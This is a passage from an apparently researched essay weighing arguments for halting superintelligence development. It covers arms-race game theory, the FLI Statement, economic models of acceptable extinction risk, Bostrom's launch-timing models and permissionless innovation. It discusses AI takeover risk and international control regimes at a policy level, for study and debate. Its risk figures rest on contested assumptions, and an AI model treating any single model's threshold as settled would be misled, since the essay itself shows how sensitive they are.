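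Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

Grace's list is good evidence against the claim that technology is unstoppable. It doesn't show that people were wise to hold back the technologies on it, or that they should stop this one. The ban on strep A trials may well have led to many deaths, and Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably call the slow progress of nuclear energy a mistake. Grace allows for this when she describes even "probably-excessive caution" as commonplace.

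Grace also rejects the charge of Luddism. If AI is very likely to destroy the world, she writes, keeping it out of a technological utopia is about as Luddite as keeping out radioactive toothpaste. A person who loves technology can still prefer good technologies to terrible ones. The comparison fits less well at Nora's 10%, because a technology that will probably cure diseases and might kill everyone is not simply a bad product. Grace's answer in that case is closer to Aguirre's. She thinks narrower AI could contribute a lot to medicine and longevity, though she notes that others disagree. Overall, she guesses that some slowing would be good, and mainly wants people to consider it properly.

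### Does the Statement on Superintelligence reverse the burden of proof?

The best-known public call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 and quoted by Scher and colleagues. It would lift a ban only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. By mid-2026 the institute's list of open letters showed about 134,000 signatures for the statement.

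The signatories disagree about whether they called for a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could well cause human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

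The wording does seem to bring back a precautionary burden of proof. The Statement gives no probability of catastrophe, and development would remain illegal until scientists agreed that it was safe.

Price replies that unequal burdens of proof are normal wherever one kind of error is much worse than the other. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency doctors admit many patients whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because they don't want to miss a heart attack. Russell defends the Statement in a similar way. His burden of proof rests on existing evidence of danger, and Nora can accept a burden of that kind.

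Nora would still want to know when the prohibition ends. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, says he doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things, and that never building it would have large downsides too. If the Statement's first condition requires only an acceptable level of risk, as Mowshowitz takes it to, it is ordinary caution with a high standard. The literal wording is stricter. Suppose two-thirds of the relevant scientists estimated the chance of extinction at 1 in a million, while the rest still thought it was high. Nora might find the majority's reasons convincing and want to go ahead, but the prohibition would stay because there would be no broad consensus.

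Public buy-in is a different sort of requirement, because the public can reject a safe technology. Nuclear power has lacked strong public support in several countries, but Yudkowsky and Soares still champion it. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Public buy-in makes more sense as a substitute for individual consent. Each customer can accept or refuse a dangerous product, but nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole species, so a public decision is the closest alternative.

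In an American poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because some of the other 95% may have been undecided.

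In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He worried about waiting "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, was surprised because he had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

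Ball's worry is serious for this view. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift their restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence. But they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, success with weaker systems would be poor evidence about superintelligence, and scientists might never reach a consensus without building the banned technology. Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence someday, so they have to hope that better theory can make up for the missing evidence.

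The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, has instead proposed delaying superintelligence until a specific date, 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A date is much easier to agree on than a standard of proof, but the danger may not have passed by then.

### Arguments that would stop too much

Campaigners for slower AI also say that it will put people out of work, spread disinformation, violate copyright and damage romantic relationships. Some people who want AI slowed because of the risk of extinction are uneasy about these arguments, because the same reasoning would have stopped many harmless technologies. The power loom put people out of work, and the printing press spread a lot of disinformation. Since technology has done so much to make people healthier and richer, there should be a strong presumption against stopping any branch of it.

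Yudkowsky and Soares share that presumption, as their praise for industrial London shows. Their argument applies to very few technologies, because specialists rarely say that an invention has a substantial chance of killing everyone.

The objection is more damaging to the wider coalition. The Statement's preamble lists economic obsolescence and loss of freedom and dignity alongside extinction. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might also require progress on unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the restrictions. A requirement to deal with unemployment first could have delayed the power loom for decades. Governments might therefore begin a halt out of ordinary caution about extinction and continue it for reasons that would have blocked much of the Industrial Revolution.

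Even a halt meant only to prevent extinction will stop some harmless systems, because nobody knows where the danger begins. In 2023 Aguirre wanted to limit training to about the scale of GPT-4, or roughly 10²⁵ computing operations. He admitted that the real danger threshold might be the next generation of AI or the one after. Companies have since trained much larger systems, and so far none has caused a catastrophe.

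The limit that Scher and colleagues proposed two years later, 10²⁴ operations, is a tenth of the earlier one, but the two would have allowed systems of about the same ability. This follows from an estimate they cite, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which makes it about nine times smaller over two years. Someone could defend an early limit in the same way that an emergency room accepts false alarms to catch heart attacks, but the useful systems it prevents are a real loss.

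### If rivals build it anyway

A more common objection is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. However, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. The harder question is whether governments would keep to a mutual halt if each could gain by breaking it.

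Grace examines this with a simple game. Two players each have possessions worth 10, and each decides whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1. If anyone builds, both players lose everything with probability *p*. If they survive, a player who built alone takes the other's 10, but if both built, each keeps what they had.

If neither player builds, neither gains or loses. A lone builder loses 1 by building, then gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* or loses 10 with probability *p*. The expected result is −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. If both build, each player's expected result is −1 − 10*p*. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 whether the rival succeeds or causes a disaster.

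| Chance of disaster (*p*) | Build alone | Both build | Abstain while the other builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 | Build, whatever the other does |
| 0.1 | 7 | −2 | −10 | Build, whatever the other does |
| 0.5 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the other does |
| 0.95 | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Abstain, whatever the other does |

If the other player abstains, building is worthwhile when 9 − 20*p* > 0, so when *p* is below 0.45. If the other player builds, it is worthwhile when −1 − 10*p* > −10, so when *p* is below 0.9. Each player therefore builds whatever the other does when *p* is below 0.45, copies the other when *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, and does not build when *p* is above 0.9.

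Yudkowsky and Soares think the world is in the last of these situations. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* they call AI development "a race to suicide" and argue that no government that understood this would want to win it. Grace compares such a case to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone would gain from it. Stopping AI would then mostly require persuading governments of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In Grace's game that state would be right to go ahead, since building alone at a 5% risk is worth 8.

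Nora's 10% is in the same range. If two governments both agreed with her, each would build, and each would end up with −2 when it could have had 0. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that a race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms. So one can argue for wanting a halt without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but the claim that rivals would willingly keep to one depends on that confidence.

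### Changing the numbers

Grace says that the payoffs are made up, and that human extinction is obviously more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. Suppose extinction has a payoff of −100 for each player, while losing to a rival stays at −10. The expected payoff from building alone is then 9 − 110*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below about 0.08. At Nora's 10%, a government that trusted the other to abstain would no longer want to build.

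A government would still build if it expected the other to build, as long as it put the danger, *p*, below 0.9, because not building would not protect it from a disaster the other caused. Trust would therefore be fragile, since a government that put the danger at only 5% would build, and one that put it at 60% would then build in response.

That conclusion assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If racing makes both sides careless, staying out may be better even when the other side is building. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% with one builder and 20% with two, and extinction still counts as −100. Joining the race gives −1 − 20 = −21. Abstaining gives −10 from the risk of extinction and −9 from the 90% chance of losing to the rival, for a total of −19.

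Grace reaches a similar result in a more complicated model, where the players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, her opponent puts everything into speed, and unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If she concentrates entirely on safety, her chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero. She should still do it, because half of the benefit of her safety work passes to the opponent, and making the opponent's AI safer is worth more to her than the chance of winning. She doesn't think these models are very good, but they do show that nobody can assume racing is rational just because a rival is racing.

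Scher and colleagues propose changing the payoffs deliberately, through a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and inspect the facilities that use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If a country broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

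In Grace's original game, an inspection system would have to stop secret projects more than seven times out of eight to deter Nora's two governments from cheating. At a 10% risk, completing a secret project is worth 8 on average, before subtracting its cost of 1. Sanctions on a government caught cheating would lower the required success rate, and so would assuming a more realistic loss from extinction.

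Yudkowsky and Soares would allow signatories to use military force against a state that persisted, and cite the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. They think saving the human race could justify even a war. That is hard to dispute at their level of confidence. Nora has to weigh the risk of nuclear war against a 10% chance of extinction, so she has much more reason to stop at inspections and sanctions. A race could also lead to war. Aguirre expects governments would be highly motivated to seize or destroy a superintelligence a rival was about to control.

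Nora can support an imperfect halt because ordinary caution, unlike maximin, counts any reduction in the risk. Grace thinks even a delay of a couple of years could be valuable, since safety research would continue, and public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly. If an imperfect treaty reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, it would save 160 million lives in expectation.

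## The case for weighing expected costs and benefits

Nora's ordinary caution already involves some calculation, because she weighs a 10% chance of extinction against what would be lost by halting. Some economists and philosophers think such calculations are enough to decide what to do. On their view, a careful society considers the possible outcomes of a technology and does whatever has the highest expected value, so it needs no separate principle of caution.

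Weighing expected costs and benefits is appealing partly because it counts everyone. If a ban delays a cure, the patients who die waiting matter as much as the people the technology might have killed. For superintelligence, however, the result depends heavily on a few assumptions. In published models, the highest acceptable chance of extinction ranges from well under 0.01% to 97%.

### How much risk is growth worth?

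To compare a risk of death with a gain in income, economists need a common unit. Most use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in danger. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. American government agencies use a figure of about that size.

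In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs expected costs and benefits to ask when people should stop using a dangerous AI. Someone with 40 years left and a life worth $10 million values each year at $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A 1% chance of losing a year of life costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gained, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, they value life more highly relative to further consumption. They should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

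How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure curvature with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If it is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare stays below a fixed limit however rich people become.

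Let *c* be consumption, with today's level set at 1. With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* times a year's consumption. This value reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which means people consume 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years, and with a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long is e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%. People with logarithmic utility should therefore accept a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. People should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

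If the AI carried a 2% annual risk instead of 1%, the expected loss would be 12% of a year's consumption from the start, and nobody in any of these three cases should switch it on. Jones says both risks are "completely made up".

Jones's second model is closer to the single gamble that most people have in mind when they argue about a halt. Extinction happens either as soon as people adopt the AI or never. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

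| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds surprisingly little welfare in the lower two rows. With a risk aversion of 2, welfare today is 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7. Jumping to the maximum would gain one-seventh of it, but ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting later years. The jump therefore adds only the other half, about 7.1% of the maximum.

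The ceiling on the value of extra consumption does not apply to longer lives. Halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, that makes a life worth about a third more, so people should accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything in exchange, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. Higher consumption adds the remaining few percentage points to the acceptable risk.

With a risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, Nora's 10% risk is twice the acceptable level if AI only makes people richer, but about a third of the acceptable level if AI also halves mortality. Her decision would therefore depend almost entirely on whether she expects AI to reduce mortality that much.

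Jones points out that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is much worse. Jones also notes that it leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The second omission makes the model less useful for judging a temporary halt, because someone who would accept a 25% risk rather than never have the technology might still prefer to wait ten years for a 5% risk.

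### A far more pessimistic result

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of human extinction a benevolent planner would accept, and their answers are much lower. In their model, consumption grows by around 30% a year if an AI that shares human goals takes over, compared with 1.75% without a takeover. If the AI that takes over doesn't share those goals, it kills everyone immediately. The model doesn't count longer lives as a benefit.

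With a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if utility were logarithmic. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the figure falls to 0.28%. (Their results table gives a probability of 0.0028; the 0.0028% in their text is a misprint.) With a risk aversion of 2, it is about 0.001%. The planner would reject Nora's 10% at a risk aversion of either 1.5 or 2.

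Much of this pessimism comes from how they scale consumption. Their utility function gives life no value at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With a risk aversion of 1.5, for example, the acceptable risk is roughly 0.61 divided by the square root of this multiple. The figure looks more like a yearly income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. People that far above subsistence already have nearly all the welfare the function allows, so growth can add almost nothing. With a risk aversion of 2, these people would value a year of life at about 47,000 years' consumption, whereas Jones puts it at six. For a cautious planner who expects no medical benefits, Jones's range of 2% to 7% is more believable.

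Because of discounting, the same planner who refuses a 1% chance of immediate extinction would, with a risk aversion of 1.5, accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare that far in the future counts for only about 0.3% of welfare today. Anyone who finds this result appalling has a reason to distrust the discount rate, which several of the other results also depend on.

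### How much should people spend on safety?

If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, governments still have to decide how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

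If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual output per person of about $85,000. The sum covers the rest of a person's life, so people could spread it over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives. They should spend less if the money would remove only part of the risk.

Jones builds these points into a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety. If *s* is the share that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

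*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1% and effectiveness is only 0.01, the product of the three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income on safety.

In his main case, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending this much to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point follows from the high value people place on their own lives. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

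Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2% and also varying how much spending could reduce it, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%.

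Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption. This happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate, the number of years available, and the amount people would pay to remove that risk, measured in years of output. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective.

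In the model, the best amount to spend on safety research can be zero either because the danger is slight or because money can't reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares fear something close to the second case, since they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. A result of zero in that case would be a reason not to fund safety research, but it wouldn't follow that people should build the technology.

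The shortcut of multiplying the risk by $10 million also fails for large risks. For Nora's 10% risk, it implies that everyone should pay $1 million, which most people don't have. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from much smaller risks, so we can't assume that it scales up in proportion to larger ones.

### Russian roulette or surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find ways to prevent ageing and cure most diseases. The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom had done much to make extinction from AI a serious subject.

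He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching superintelligence now kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise provides this medicine. Launching raises life expectancy if

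(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. If success raised life expectancy to only 60 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, so *x* would have to be below 33%. Even this modest benefit would justify a risk three times as large as Nora's.

The 97% cut-off depends on valuing every year of a very long life equally. If people discount future years at 3%, 1,400 years of life expectancy is worth about 33 years today and 40 years is worth about 18, so the cut-off falls to 44%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though they would live just as long on average as if they declined. He adds both discounting and this risk aversion to his later models. The results are more cautious, but substantial risks often remain acceptable.

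### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option that most supporters of a halt want, which is to wait. Bostrom therefore adds a rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Waiting makes a launch safer, but in the meantime about 2.5% of people die each year and lose their chance of a much longer life. In the simplest version, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

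(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the death rate now (1/40 a year), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
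| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | None |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1 year |

When safety research is very slow, waiting hardly reduces the risk, and people who wait mostly die of other causes. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are best at intermediate speeds, when research reduces the risk slowly but still quickly enough to be worth the deaths during the wait. Bostrom also finds that if the initial risk is extremely high and research achieves almost nothing, people should never launch.

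These waits are also sensitive to the discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years, but without discounting they should launch immediately.

In a more elaborate model, researchers make their fastest progress just after they have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before anyone deploys it fully, because they can then test the actual system and use it in safety research. Bostrom concludes that the best pause often comes at that stage and lasts from a few months to a few years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models safety tests, which let people launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. He assumes these tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so they wouldn't help much in deciding whether Nora's estimate was right.

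The advice to hurry at first depends on people being able to study such a system safely. If Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest problems will appear only once a failure would be irreversible, the period when Bostrom expects people to learn the most is also the most dangerous, so an earlier halt makes more sense.

### Badly designed pauses

Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. If governments exempted military projects, more of the work would move into the armed forces, with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also gradually become permanent.

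He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, while in his model a 50% risk can justify waiting nine years.

An international prohibition could last long enough, but Bostrom worries that it could also last far too long, because no country would be left where development could continue. He also worries that enforcing it might require a dangerous concentration of power. He is more sympathetic to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has similar inspections but no fixed end, so it is at greater risk of becoming permanent.

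These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and most of them would apply to any ambitious treaty. Bostrom lists them without estimating how likely they are. Fully weighing the costs and benefits would require those probabilities as well as the probability of extinction.

### Future generations

Most of the criticism of Bostrom's paper is that its calculation gives no weight to the people who would never be born if everyone died. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In 2003 Bostrom had shown that, if those people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

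One critic illustrated the problem with a different bargain, in which a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the bargain is worth taking by Bostrom's first test, but most people would call it monstrous. A 97% chance of killing everyone seems even worse, because the survivors in the first case could have children and rebuild.

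Bostrom replied that his first model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be highly misleading to take it as a claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even when the expected results are the same. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but in making it he concedes that a fair count of expected gains and losses can't settle the question alone.

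He replied to the wider complaint by saying that he sees the focus on existing people as only one component of a more complicated ethical view, and thinks it worth working out what each component implies. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Critics answered that governments plan decades or centuries ahead for nuclear waste and climate change, and that people can think extinction worse than the deaths of everyone now alive without valuing future people equally.

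Giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk in these models. Jones did this with a much lower discount rate. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI didn't affect mortality. If AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk rose from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. But that result assumes that people who decline AI now will never find another way to halve mortality. If they could wait a century for safer AI or better medicine, most of those future generations would live longer anyway.

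### Consent and unequal gains

Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to surgery, but patients can refuse surgery, and Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never discusses whether the world's population has agreed to the risk. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks instead for the support of a solid majority of people worldwide. He doubts that most of them would risk even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

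Bostrom answers that an analysis of the risks can help a patient decide without taking the decision away. That is true, but the analysis is only useful to patients if it reflects what they want. Many people care about their grandchildren, or the world continuing after them, as well as how long they will live. Bostrom discusses concern for living relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out, because young people who have time to wait also love parents who don't.

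Growiec and Prettner also worry that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to this kind of risk, will probably make the decision. Their attitude to risk matters a great deal in a model where the acceptable risk falls from 45% to 0.28% as risk aversion rises from 1 to 1.5.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the gains are distributed. Suppose only one person in ten would get the new medicine while everyone else kept their 40 years. The average after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so a launch would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%. But at a 50% risk, nine people in ten would lose half their expected remaining life, with no chance of gaining any.

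Even with equal access, people of different ages would accept different levels of risk. If a successful launch added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 5 years left would gain at any risk below 80%, but a person with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones also expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people for the same rise in living standards. Both arguments assume that poor people would receive the benefits.

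### Does anyone need superintelligence for longer lives?

These arguments depend mostly on the prospect of longer life. Without it, the acceptable risk in Jones's second model falls to about 7% at most for people with a risk aversion of 2 or more, even if AI makes consumption infinite. In Bostrom's first model, it falls to zero unless superintelligence improves life in some other way. So it matters whether superintelligence would provide life-extending medicine and whether people could get that medicine by safer means.

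If Aguirre is even partly right about what specialised systems could do, the benefit of superintelligence is only the years of life it adds beyond what those systems would provide. Bostrom allows that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today would still be alive to benefit. He has told critics that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile, though he notes it has been slow so far.

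Critics object that he treats this as a variation on his model when he should have estimated its probability. This is a good objection, because someone who gives safer medicine a 50% chance of working within 20 years has much more reason to wait than someone who gives it 2%, and an expected-value calculation should reflect that difference.

### When the worst case swamps the sum

A more basic objection comes from the economics of climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman proved what economists call the dismal theorem, which shows that under certain conditions the expected loss from very unlikely disasters is infinite and so outweighs everything else in the calculation. Sunstein's conditions for considering maximin include the fat-tailed risks that Weitzman described.

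A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person's welfare is −1/*c*, where *c* is again consumption and today's level is 1. There is a 1% chance that consumption will fall to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it will fall to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it will fall to a thousandth, and so on without end. Welfare in these cases is −10, −100 and −1,000. Multiplied by its probability, each case contributes −0.1 to expected welfare, and an endless series of these contributions adds up to minus infinity. If each worse collapse were a hundred times less likely than the one before, the contributions would be −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on, adding up to only about −0.11.

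Weitzman argued that people with little evidence about extreme outcomes should expect a fatter tail in the probability distribution. They don't know how widely the possible outcomes spread, and this extra uncertainty should make them consider extremes more likely. This reasoning applies to superintelligence at least as well as to the climate.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The probability of a loss must fall slowly enough as the loss grows, and welfare must drop without limit as consumption approaches zero. A person with such a utility function would give up almost everything to remove the tiniest chance of losing all consumption, and nobody behaves like that. Weitzman himself suggested capping the loss with something like the value of a statistical life, which makes the expected loss finite but very sensitive to the cap.

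Jones and Bostrom avoid the infinite sum by giving death a value of zero, which makes even extinction a finite loss. It also means nothing in their models can be worse than death. Some of Bostrom's critics think a misaligned superintelligence, or a few people in control of an aligned one, might keep everyone else alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as a good life is good, the cut-off in his first model would fall from 97% to 49%. If those years were ten times as bad, it would fall to just under 9%, so launching at Nora's 10% would be a mistake.

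## The case for proceeding and building resilience

Bostrom and Nora disagree about how much risk to accept, but both treat superintelligence as a single gamble that people can take, refuse or postpone. Many writers on technology think progress usually comes instead from trying something, seeing it go wrong in ways nobody predicted, and fixing it. On this view, a careful society lets developers go ahead, corrects harms as they appear and makes itself resilient.

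### Innovation without permission

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance must make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. The Wingspread statement instead put the burden of proof on the proponents of an activity.

One of Thierer's examples is the internet, which nobody could use commercially until 1989. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, was illegal and antisocial. Thierer thinks the people who made the rule meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing. Such losses are easy to overlook because people don't notice the absence of products that were never made.

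This default assumes that most inventions do much more good than harm, that people will adapt to the ones that worry them, and that regulators can't foresee most of what will go wrong. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer points out that a rule written in advance may forbid harmless products and still miss a danger nobody thought of. He generally prefers remedies that apply after the harm, such as lawsuits and product recalls. This is a strong argument against Felix's demand for proof of safety, since people often have to use a technology to learn whether it is safe.

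Thierer allows exceptions. In *How much precaution is wise* (2019), he accepts that governments are right to restrict uranium and bazookas, that large aircraft and medicines deserve extra scrutiny before sale, and that gene editing will need some controls in advance. By 2022 he thought autonomous weapons also warranted the strictest controls. But he calls it imprudent to ban all new AI because it might one day lead to a "Terminator scenario".

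The 2019 essay supports an outright ban only if the risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. The 2022 essay lists similar conditions for the most extreme controls, but joins them with "or" instead of "and". This difference matters greatly for superintelligence. If a danger must meet every condition, Nora's 10% doesn't justify a ban, because it is too low to count as highly probable. If one condition is enough, any irreversible harm qualifies, however unlikely, and the exception becomes nearly as strict as Felix's rule.

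Thierer can't intend that, so the demanding version is presumably closer to his view. But under that version, regulators could ban something almost certain to kill a million people but not something with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* describes a more sensible test, under which regulators must show that a development "could have irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic consequences". This test doesn't require a high probability, though "could" sets a very low bar.

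Bostrom wrote that people cannot approach existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, by trial and error. Thierer replies in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that this doesn't make precaution the right default. He thinks stopping technological development would end nearly all invention, which would be an existential catastrophe of its own. That is a good answer to someone who wants to stop technology in general, but Nora wants to stop only one branch of it.

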